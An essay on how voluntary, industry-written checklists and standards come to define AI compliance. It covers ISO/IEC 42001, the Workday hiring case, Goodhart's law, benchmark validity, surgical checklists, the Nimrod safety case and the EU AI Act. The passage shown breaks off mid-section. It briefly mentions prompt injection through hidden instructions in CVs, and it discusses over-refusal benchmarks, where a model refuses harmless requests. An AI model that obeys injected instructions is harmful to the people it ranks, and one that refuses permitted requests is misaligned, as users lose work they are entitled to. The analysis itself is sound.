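# Industry-written checklists as the working definition of AI compliance

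## What compliance checklists are and who writes them

A compliance checklist breaks a broad legal duty into items that a company can complete one by one and show to others. Laws on artificial intelligence mostly state the duty, such as managing risk or keeping a system robust. Standards bodies, trade groups, volunteers, software companies and government agencies write the items. Most of these checklists are nominally voluntary, but companies, auditors and customers often treat a completed one as proof that the company obeys the law.

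When an employer's lawyers ask whether software that ranks job applicants is lawful and safe, the vendor can show them three documents, none of them written by a legislature. The first is a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages its AI work. The second is a report from a fairness toolkit, a software package that compares how often the ranking favours different groups, such as men and women. The third is a list of ten security risks from OWASP, a volunteer community of security specialists, with each risk ticked off.

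Workday (2025), whose personnel software more than 11,000 organisations use, announced in June 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified it to ISO 42001. A second firm, Coalfire, had attested that its AI programme was in line with the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Dayforce, another seller of personnel software, has announced the same certification and attestation. Workday is also the defendant in Mobley v. Workday, a class action in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, but found it plausible that Workday acted as an agent of employers who had handed over the work of advancing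 and rejecting candidates. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims in June 2026. Lawyers at Duane Morris point out that this was not a ruling on the merits, so the case has not settled whether the software discriminates. The certificate and the attestation do little to settle that either, because they concern Workday's programme for governing AI and the plaintiffs are complaining about what happened to their applications.

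### Why laws leave the detail to others

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats software for ranking job applicants as high-risk and requires its provider to run a risk-management system. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the provider must identify known and foreseeable risks and reduce what remains to a "reasonable" level, judged by the state of the art. An engineer cannot build to that requirement because it doesn't specify how many test CVs are enough, which occupations they should come from, or how large a gap between groups is still reasonable.

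Legislators usually defend leaving such questions open by citing expertise, trade and speed. *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, a circular that the US Office of Management and Budget revised in 2016, directs federal agencies to prefer standards from private consensus bodies to standards that the government writes for itself. An agency may depart from this if the private standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, but it has to report why. The policy's stated aims are to save the government the cost of writing its own standards, to draw on private expertise and to promote trade.

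The trade argument is probably the strongest of these. A World Trade Organization agreement encourages countries to base their technical rules on international standards where they exist, with broad exceptions for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate. A vendor that sells the same ranking product in Ohio and Portugal would much rather document it once.

Speed is a weaker argument for industry-written checklists than it seems. A committee can revise a technical document without waiting for a parliament, but ISO standards still take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Roberts and Ziosi report this in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, for which they interviewed 50 AI standards experts. Several of the experts thought the process was ill-equipped for cutting-edge AI. The argument is stronger for trade consortia and volunteer groups, which move faster partly because they have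 fewer procedures for hearing objections.

Technical expertise also has limits in standard-setting. Under the US circular, agencies can ordinarily give less scrutiny to standards on units or test methods than to standards "that embody factors that are less objective". The amount of unequal treatment allowed in a hiring tool is surely one of these less objective factors. One expert told Roberts and Ziosi that standardisation began with purely technical questions of measurement and that its practitioners have no tradition of handling social ones.

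A definite list is valuable to vendors. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof of adequacy and every assessor would have to judge unfamiliar evidence. A standard turns the duty to comply into tasks, documents and checks, so managers can budget for the work and staff know when they have finished. Following a standard can also help a company legally in the EU. According to the European Commission, if the standard is officially cited, it is up to the authorities to disprove conformity.

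### Standards, audits and certificates

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. ISO/IEC 42001 fits this definition, but the OWASP list and the toolkit report do not. Some scholars prefer a wider definition. Büthe and Mattli, whom Roberts and Ziosi quote, include any rules by which expert bodies prescribe quality or performance, in law or in fact. This is closer to how customers treat these documents, but it hides a difference in procedure. To qualify as a voluntary consensus body under the US circular, an organisation must be open to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by general agreement,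 which need not be unanimous. A software company doesn't have to meet any of these requirements to publish a toolkit.

A standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, as Bisconti and Galisai explain, so a company can conform without following any of the recommendations.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 51-page management-system standard published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how its product behaves. ISO (2023) describes following it as putting policies and procedures in place across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". ISO 9001, the much older quality-management standard, works the same way. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, published by ISO and IAF, the international association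 of accreditation bodies, warns customers that an organisation's certificate does not mean its product is certified.

In an audit, an auditor compares what an organisation does and records with a list of requirements. For ISO/IEC 42001, the certification body DQS describes a two-stage audit, then a certificate, then periodic surveillance to keep it valid. Certification is the written assurance given at the end of the audit. ISO defines it as the work of an independent body and does not certify organisations itself. Accreditation is an accreditation body's formal recognition that a certification body is fit to certify. People in the trade confuse the two terms. Workday, for example, called its certificates "accreditations" in its announcement, although in ISO's vocabulary an audit firm holds accreditation and its client holds a certificate.

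Conformity assessment means any way of showing that a product or organisation meets its requirements. Under the US circular, it covers laboratory testing, inspection, certification and a supplier's own declaration. The hiring vendor could therefore complete some forms of it without any outsider looking at its software.

### Who writes the documents

International AI standards come from a joint committee of ISO and IEC, in which 45 countries participate and another 25 observe. Each participating country has one vote, and experts join through their national standards bodies. The European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in 2021. It now drafts standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request, on subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard unchanged, and often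 prefer to. But the Commission wanted a different standard from ISO/IEC 42001, because the aims and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. A vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not prove to a European customer that the vendor complies with the Act, even if the audit was good.

Consortia write for their members or for those who do business with their members. The major payment-card brands, for example, founded the council that sets security rules for any shop that handles card data. In AI, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, publishes technical reports, and the engineering consortium MLCommons publishes benchmarks. Roberts and Ziosi found that such documents often function much like formal standards, and that the groups writing them work more closely with AI companies than ISO's committees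 do.

Volunteers, many of whom work in the security industry, write OWASP's top-ten lists. The lists are meant to educate practitioners and have no criterion for passing or failing. Several large software vendors also write and give away fairness toolkits, and each vendor decides which measures of fairness its toolkit computes.

NIST's frameworks are voluntary, but industry did not write them. NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, developed its *AI Risk Management Framework* over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. Workday says that it supplied technical expertise throughout and that NIST made it the first case study of the framework in use. But NIST decided what the framework said, and NIST answers to the government. In July 2025 the White House instructed it to remove references to misinformation, climate change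 and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the notice above NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and a revision is in progress. A trade association might give in to such pressure, but the White House could not order it to make the changes. Coalfire's attestation for Workday, by contrast, is a private firm's opinion on how well a company follows a public document.

### Three kinds of item

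Whoever writes it, a checklist can contain three kinds of item, and the hiring software has an example of each.

A process item is complete when the company does something regularly. The vendor might require a named employee to review the ranking model for bias before every release. An auditor can confirm this from interviews, calendars and minutes.

A document item is met if a document exists and has the right contents. The vendor might have to keep a written description of the CVs it trained the model on, or give employers instructions that state the software's known limits.

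A checklist item that sets a measured limit is complete only when the software itself passes a test. If the software's ranking puts forward 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's. Under the American four-fifths rule, a rate below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's may indicate discrimination, so this software would fail a checklist that uses 80 per cent as its limit.

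Some items look like measured limits but only require a measurement. If a list requires the vendor to test the ranking for bias and record the result, the vendor can find the 70 per cent, record it and tick the box. The item becomes a limit only when somebody adds a threshold and a rule for what happens when the software misses it. The ten ticks on the security list are even harder to classify. A tick beside "prompt injection" (hiding instructions to the model inside a CV) might mean that the vendor attacked its own software a thousand times and counted the failures, or only that somebody held a meeting about the risk.

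General AI standards focus heavily on processes and documents, for good reason. Bisconti and Galisai argue that no single threshold can make sense across every sector, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards set the methods and separate profiles for each sector set the numbers. This seems right, but where nobody has written the profile for hiring, the vendor must choose its own limit or do without one.

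### How a voluntary document comes to count as compliance

There are six main routes by which a document that nobody has to follow becomes the working definition of compliance.

- Legal presumption: under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is taken to meet the requirements which that standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.
- Safe harbour: some laws protect a company from liability, wholly or in part, if it followed a named framework, and NIST's is among those named.
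- Contract and procurement: a customer can make a certificate a condition of the sale, or of the right to tender at all.
- Insurance: an insurer can ask for a certificate or a completed questionnaire before it offers cover or sets a premium.
- Audit habit: auditors bring the same list to client after client, and clients prepare for that list, until people in the trade mean the list when they talk of compliance.
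- Reasonable care: a court that has to decide whether a company was careless can look at the documents which careful companies in the same business follow.

Legal presumption and safe harbour generally need a legislature to act. The other routes do not, which makes them hard to observe, and Roberts and Ziosi note that no public dataset records who has adopted which standard. Their interviewees reported low take-up of international AI standards, except for ISO/IEC 42001. They also doubted that contracts would drive adoption as strongly as in industries where a few buyers can dictate terms to suppliers, because AI models are sold to customers in every sector. Hiring software may be different. Workday's customers include more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 500, and if such companies all ask for the same certificate, sellers will get it even if no law mentions it.

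## What a passed checklist shows about safety

Employers who ask for a certificate mostly want to know whether the software will treat their applicants fairly and resist manipulation. How much they can learn about this from a completed checklist depends on how closely its items correspond to the software's behaviour, and on what vendors do once they know the items.

### Safety properties and proxies

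A safety property is a claim about how a system behaves. To be testable, it must specify the system, the conditions, the behaviour and the tolerated failure rate. For the hiring software, the system might be version 4.2 of the ranking model, and the conditions might be vacancies for office jobs in the United States with at least 200 applicants. The behaviour might be that the software puts women forward at 80 per cent or more of the rate for men, with a tolerated failure rate of five vacancies in every hundred. The vendor's records don't affect whether this claim is true. If the vendor leaves out the version number, the claim will be carried over to next month's update without a test. If it leaves out the conditions, somebody will eventually apply a result from office jobs to nursing.

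A checklist item is evidence that a system has a particular safety property. People use the item as a proxy because it is easier to check than the property itself. It can relate to the property in several ways.

A checklist item is necessary if no system can be safe without meeting it, and sufficient if meeting it guarantees safety. Suppose safety means that applicants cannot change their ranking by hiding instructions in a CV. Ignoring one well-known hidden instruction is then necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because applicants can write other instructions. Sufficient items are rare outside physical processes. A temperature limit in food processing comes close, because enough heat for long enough kills the bacteria.

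Many checklist items are merely correlated with safety. Careful vendors are probably more likely than careless ones to have a named employee who reviews the model for bias, so having one is weak evidence that a vendor is careful. But such a reviewer is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair software. Most process and document items are like this, and they stay informative only as long as careless vendors don't bother with them.

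### How much a pass is worth

Suppose there are 1,000 hiring systems on the market and 200 of them are unsafe, meaning that they lack some agreed safety property. If 95 per cent of the safe systems and 60 per cent of the unsafe ones pass a checklist, then 760 safe systems and 120 unsafe ones pass. An employer who picks at random from these 880 systems has a 13.6 per cent chance of getting an unsafe one, a modest improvement on the 20 per cent chance without a checklist. A failure is much more informative, because 80 of the 120 systems that fail are unsafe.

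Now suppose that vendors with unsafe systems learn to satisfy the checklist. They write the missing policies, appoint the missing reviewer and tune their models to the published test questions, until 90 per cent of the unsafe systems pass. Of the 940 systems that now pass, 180 are unsafe, so an employer who chooses one of them has a 19.1 per cent chance of getting an unsafe system. The checklist has become almost useless for choosing between systems, even though more vendors comply with it.

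Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tended to break down once governments relied on them to control the economy. The usual paraphrase is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen without anyone cheating, because a vendor with a limited budget will spend it on what the auditor will check.

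The result depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. Before the check, the odds that a system is unsafe are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The odds after a pass are 0.25 times the pass rate of unsafe systems, divided by the pass rate of safe systems. If 60 per cent of unsafe systems and 95 per cent of safe systems pass, the odds fall to 0.158, which is the 13.6 per cent probability above. If 90 per cent of unsafe systems pass instead, the odds fall only to 0.237, a probability of 19.1 per cent. If safe and unsafe systems pass at the same rate, a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

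Vendors may repair some unsafe systems as they prepare for the checklist, although the pessimistic version also assumes that they change only their paperwork. If they repair half of the unsafe systems, employers end up better off than before anyone studied the checklist, even though 90 per cent of the remaining unsafe systems pass.

| Situation | Safe systems available | Unsafe systems available | Unsafe share |
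|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 800 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Checklist, before vendors study it | 760 | 120 | 13.6% |
| Vendors study it, systems unchanged | 760 | 180 | 19.1% |
| Vendors study it and repair half of the unsafe systems | 855 | 90 | 9.5% |

The break-even point is about 57 repairs among the 200 unsafe systems. The calculation also holds the pass rate of safe systems at 95 per cent. If only 70 per cent of them passed, perhaps because small vendors couldn't afford the paperwork, the unsafe share in the second row would rise from 13.6 to 17.6 per cent.

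How much a passed checklist shows about safety depends largely on whether vendors can pass its items without improving anything. They can satisfy an item that asks for a document by writing one. To pass a measured limit on data they have never seen, they generally have to change the software, which is a good reason to prefer measured limits where somebody knows how to set them.

### Why AI behaviour is hard to turn into items

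Measured limits are hard to set for AI partly because the same software can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a model that predicts equipment failure. The prediction does little by itself, and the risk comes from how operators interpret it, how they reschedule maintenance and how false alarms affect their trust. Similarly, if a recruiter uses hiring software only to decide the order in which to read every CV, a small bias in the scores may do little damage. If the recruiter reads only the top ten, the same bias can affect who gets an interview. A test of the software alone would give the same result in both cases.

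Some of the people who deal with the software are trying to beat it. When a vendor blocks one hidden instruction, applicants can try another wording, and a published checklist shows them which wordings vendors already test. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should require periodically refreshed libraries of simulated attacks, and adversarial testing by teams independent of the developers. This is better than a fixed list, but it still only shows how the software handled attacks that the testers had thought of.

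An AI system can change after it passes an audit. A vendor that releases a new model every month and is audited once a year will ship about a dozen versions between audits. Even without a new release, the mix of applicants can shift until the old test results no longer apply. Testing everything again after each change could cost too much, so Bisconti and Galisai want standards to specify what a provider monitors continuously, what it tests periodically and which changes trigger a formal reassessment. If a standard leaves these triggers vague, the provider can decide that no update is significant enough to require reassessment.

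Many AI models also give different outputs to the same input on different runs, so an assessor who repeats a test may not get the vendor's result. Bisconti and Galisai therefore redefine reproducibility to require that the measured property, such as the error rate, stay stable when the tester varies the conditions in a controlled way, even if the outputs differ.

### Whether AI tests measure what their names suggest

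All of this assumes that testers can measure the behaviour. Much AI testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use the term "construct validity", borrowed from psychology, for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences with a team of 29 experts. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48 per cent of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed definition. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. About 12 per cent took their test items only from readily available data, which can distort results in unexpected ways. Exams that forbid calculators, for instance, use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on them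 is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

The reviewers also found that only 16 per cent of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The hiring software that puts forward 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women shows why this matters. If the vendor tests it on 100 men and 100 women drawn at random, the software will pass an 80 per cent limit by luck about three times in ten. With 1,000 of each, it will pass about once in 25 tests. A checklist that sets the limit but not the sample size gives a vendor of unsafe software a decent chance of passing honestly, and a better one if the vendor can run the test twice.

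In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, discarded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared the rankings from the rest. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in roughly the same order, while a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark should agree less. But among the safety benchmarks (for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content), the correlation between two rankings was often close to zero or negative. A vendor could therefore choose a bias benchmark on which its model does well and truthfully tick "tested for bias".

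BBQ is a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was higher by 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also report that this accuracy score is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model. If a hiring vendor builds on such a model and quotes the score as its bias test, the score may mostly reflect how well the model reasons.

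The benchmarks may be well made even though they agree only weakly, because each may measure a different kind of bias, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not separate out general ability, which may raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once. But if there are several kinds of bias, it is a mistake for a checklist to cover them with a single box.

Some of the tests worked better. Researchers built over-refusal benchmarks, which measure how often a model turns down harmless requests, because refusal benchmarks alone could not show when a model was too cautious. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on over-refusal, as the designers had expected. A checklist that tested only refusal would reward a model for refusing nearly everything.

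### Checklists in the operating theatre

The best evidence that a checklist can make people safer comes from surgery, where researchers counted deaths as well as completed steps. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team checks, for example, that they have the right patient, that they gave any antibiotics within the hour before the incision, and that no sponges are missing.

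*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. Teams carried out all six of the safety steps the study tracked, such as the sponge count, for 34 per cent of patients before the checklist and 57 per cent afterwards. That increase seems rather small to explain why the death rate nearly halved, so something else probably helped, perhaps better communication or the attention that came with the study. At the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance (P = 0.18).

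Governments and hospitals adopted the list quickly. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and hospitals across the province reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant in either adjusted analysis (P = 0.07 and P = 0.13). The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

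These results conflict less than they appear to. The Ontario estimate is compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase, so it rules out a halving but not a moderate benefit. The Ontario study also included more low-risk patients, who have less to gain. About 61 per cent of its operations were outpatient procedures, compared with about 10 per cent in the eight-hospital study. This can't fully explain the difference, though, because deaths among Ontario's inpatients fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, which was also not a significant change.

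The Ontario teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the reported figures in an editorial published with the study. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital whose results give this explanation some support. After the checklist became mandatory there, staff completed it fully for only 39 per cent of operations, and the odds of death fell only among those patients. But staff may skip items when a patient is desperately ill, so some of the patients with incomplete checklists were probably more likely to die anyway.

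Training may also explain why the results differed. Ontario did not require formal team training, and most of the other studies with large benefits combined the checklist with training or a wider safety programme. The eight hospitals in the original study each had a local leader, backing from management and a visit from the lead investigators. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals used some educational programme or special intervention, and the early adopters, presumably the keener hospitals, did no better than the rest.

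The early results may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. People tend to work more carefully when they know researchers are watching (the Hawthorne effect), and a before-and-after comparison without a control group can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time. The Ontario study has the same weakness, but Urbach and colleagues argue that surgery tends to get safer over time, which should have made the checklist look better than it was. They add that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. Six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist, and three had significantly more. Among 101 hospitals, about five such changes would be expected by chance, yet each of the six that improved could have published a favorable result.

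Later research has not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the checklist, includes an American study in which staff received team training and coaching. Infections after colorectal surgery fell by about half, but the overall death rate stayed at around 1 per cent.

The checklist probably helps where teams use it as intended, though less than the first study suggested. Ontario's completion rates are very weak evidence of whether teams there used it that way. Goodhart's law predicts a rate near 100 per cent with no clear change in deaths when a ministry publishes the rate, but the same result would be expected if the checklist had little effect.

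AI checklists are in a weaker position than surgical ones. Surgeons use their list while they can still prevent the mistake, whereas a vendor often fills in its list to satisfy somebody else. Hospitals also learn within weeks whether a patient survived, but an employer may never find out that the software rejected a good applicant.

### Safety cases and the loss of Nimrod XV230

The main alternative to a checklist is a safety case. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. British industry moved towards safety cases after a 1974 law replaced many detailed workplace rules with general goals. They became compulsory for offshore installations after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people.

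A hiring vendor would begin its safety case by stating the safety property, including the system version, the conditions and the tolerated failure rate. It would then break this into smaller claims, such as that the test CVs resemble those of real applicants, that hidden instructions don't change the ranking and that monitoring will catch a shift in the applicant pool. Each claim needs evidence and a reason why the evidence is enough. The vendor can complete a checklist item by showing that it ran a bias test, but in a safety case it has to explain why that test supports a conclusion about next year's applicants. A sceptical reader can then challenge the explanation.

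Bisconti and Galisai recommend this approach for AI under the broader name of assurance cases. They reason that for many AI systems nobody can explain the inner workings in a way that engineers would accept as proof of safety, so the case has to rest on tests, statistics and argument. They want providers to update the case whenever they retrain the model, change the data or face new operating conditions.

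Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. The standard example is the RAF's Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in the lower fuselage. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the accident.

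The errors were basic. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system in the area where the fire started, but there was none there. It also stated that the hot pipe was used only while the engines were starting, but crews used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 operational aircraft were having about one such leak a fortnight. Anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected much of this, but hardly any of them knew the document existed.

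The checks on the document also failed. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and did not tell its customer how many were unfinished. The Ministry's team later labelled the fatal hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a "tickbox" exercise.

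The problem went beyond one careless project. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen faults that he had found in military safety cases generally. Consultants who had perhaps never seen the aircraft wrote them at great length, minor hazards got as much space as catastrophic ones, and auditors looked at the process and not the substance. Similar complaints had come up in an earlier inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A safety case also turns back into a checklist, though a longer and more expensive one, when engineers build the argument by going through a safety standard clause by clause. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose work the Military Aviation Authority summarises, warned that some engineers do this.

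Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" and did not recommend abolishing them. He wanted the armed forces to write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming the aircraft is safe. The name addresses a more general objection, that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, attribute this worry about confirmation bias to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and consider it credible.

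Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, also found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety. Most of it consists of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of successful projects, and none of it is comparable to the surgical studies. They don't conclude that the method fails, because hardly any safety activity has been properly tested for effectiveness. They think safety cases should be compared with other ways of spending the same money and effort, such as a highly prescriptive standard written for a single domain.

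## How a private standard gains legal effect under the EU AI Act

The EU relies on standards rather than asking AI providers for a safety case. It has a formal procedure, which predates the AI Act, for giving legal effect to documents that private bodies write. Since 1985, under what the EU calls the New Approach, many of its product laws, including those for toys, lifts and machinery, have stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards.

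### From a legal duty to a draft

An essential requirement states the result a product must achieve or the hazard its maker must deal with, without prescribing a technical solution. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 15, the hiring vendor's system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure.

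The first formal step towards more detail is a standardisation request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC. The Commission sent one in 2023, before legislators had adopted the Act, and replaced it in 2025 with decision C(2025)3871. The Commission says it has asked for standards in ten areas, including logging, accuracy, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months and explain how they have involved small companies and civil society.

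The joint committee JTC 21 then writes the drafts. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered with the committee as observers. These officials explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't draft or vote. The Commission considers that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the drafters follow the procedure and the result matches the law, so it can reject a standard but can't rewrite it.

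When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry in which anyone with an interest can comment. National standards bodies then normally hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard if it passes.

### Review, citation and the presumption

The standard has no special legal effect until the Commission reviews it, finds it satisfactory, and cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

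The Commission uses its own checklist for this review, agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must be consistent with EU law and shouldn't interpret or needlessly repeat legal requirements. It should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and show in an objectively verifiable way that a product meets the law. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the manufacturer or its competence and resources.

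These criteria are demanding and favour items that a vendor can't satisfy with paperwork alone. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tested them on all the draft AI standards. The European Commission reports that the main problems concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It told the committee what was missing more than a year before the first standard was ready.

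Citation triggers the presumption of conformity in Article 40. The 2024 text, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), limits the presumption "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". An annex to each cited standard, usually called Annex ZA, shows this coverage by matching the standard's clauses to articles of the law. If the annex has no entry for an article, following the standard creates no presumption for that article. A provider that follows only part of a standard can get the presumption for that part.

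Providers may use a method other than a cited standard. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, says that a provider doing so must justify its method and produce objective evidence that it meets every requirement concerned, whereas one relying on a cited standard records which requirements it has met that way. A provider using its own method might well have the safer product, but it has more to write and less certainty that an authority will accept it.

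### Common specifications

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own technical requirements, called common specifications, through a legal act if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, deliver something that doesn't match the request, or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. The Commission can adopt them only if it has cited no suitable standard and expects to cite none within a reasonable time.

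Common specifications create the same presumption as a cited standard, but they put more pressure on providers, because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications, despite its concern about delays, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance can help a vendor understand its duties, but it creates no presumption of conformity. The Commission's reluctance is understandable, since reviewing technical requirements is easier than writing them, but it has given the standards bodies little reason to fear that the Commission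 would take over their work.

### What the presumption is worth

The presumption helps the hiring vendor less than one might expect, because under Article 43 the vendor assesses its own software whether or not it follows a harmonised standard. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration of conformity. No notified body examines the software before it goes on sale. If the vendor follows cited standards, it has less to justify, and an authority must prove that something is wrong. Its customers may also find the declaration more convincing.

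The rules differ for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people at a distance by their faces or infers emotions from their facial expressions. Article 43 lets the provider of such a system choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must assess the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body for the restricted part.

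| | Hiring software | Biometric systems |
|---|---|---|
| Provider applies cited standards in full | Self-assessment, with the presumption | Provider may choose self-assessment, with the presumption |
| Provider applies them in part or not at all | Self-assessment, with a presumption only for the parts applied | Notified body |
| No standards or common specifications exist | Self-assessment, without a presumption | Notified body |

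A cited standard can thus replace an outside assessor for some of the most intrusive systems the Act allows. This makes sense if the assessor's main job is to exercise judgement where no agreed standard exists, but less sense if it is to catch careless or dishonest providers. The provider itself decides whether it has applied the standards in full, and an authority may discover a mistake only after the system is in use.

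### How an authority can rebut the presumption

Suppose an authority tests the hiring software and finds that it puts women forward at 70 per cent of the rate for men. If the vendor has followed only a standard on quality management, the authority has no presumption to rebut about the software's data or accuracy. If the vendor has also followed a cited standard on data, the authority must show that the software still breaches the Act. It might show that the vendor misapplied the standard, or that the standard did not address the source of the bias. Article 79 lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard among the possible reasons for a breach.

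To build its case, the authority can require the vendor's documentation and get access to the data on which the vendor trained and tested the software. Even if it finds that the software complies with the Act, Article 82 requires it to order corrective measures if the software still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Conformity therefore does not give the vendor immunity. How much protection it gives in practice probably depends on how many specialists the authorities can afford, because the presumption of conformity stands if nobody has the staff to test it.

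Once the Commission has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard itself does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A rejected applicant who thinks the standard is too weak can't file an objection and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to file one.

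### Two court judgments on private standards

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat cited standards as purely private documents. The first arose from a dispute over a Dublin youth centre that James Elliott Construction had built on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The building cracked when pyrite in the rock swelled. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the harmonised standard for such rock, which raised the question of whether the EU court could interpret a private body's document at all.

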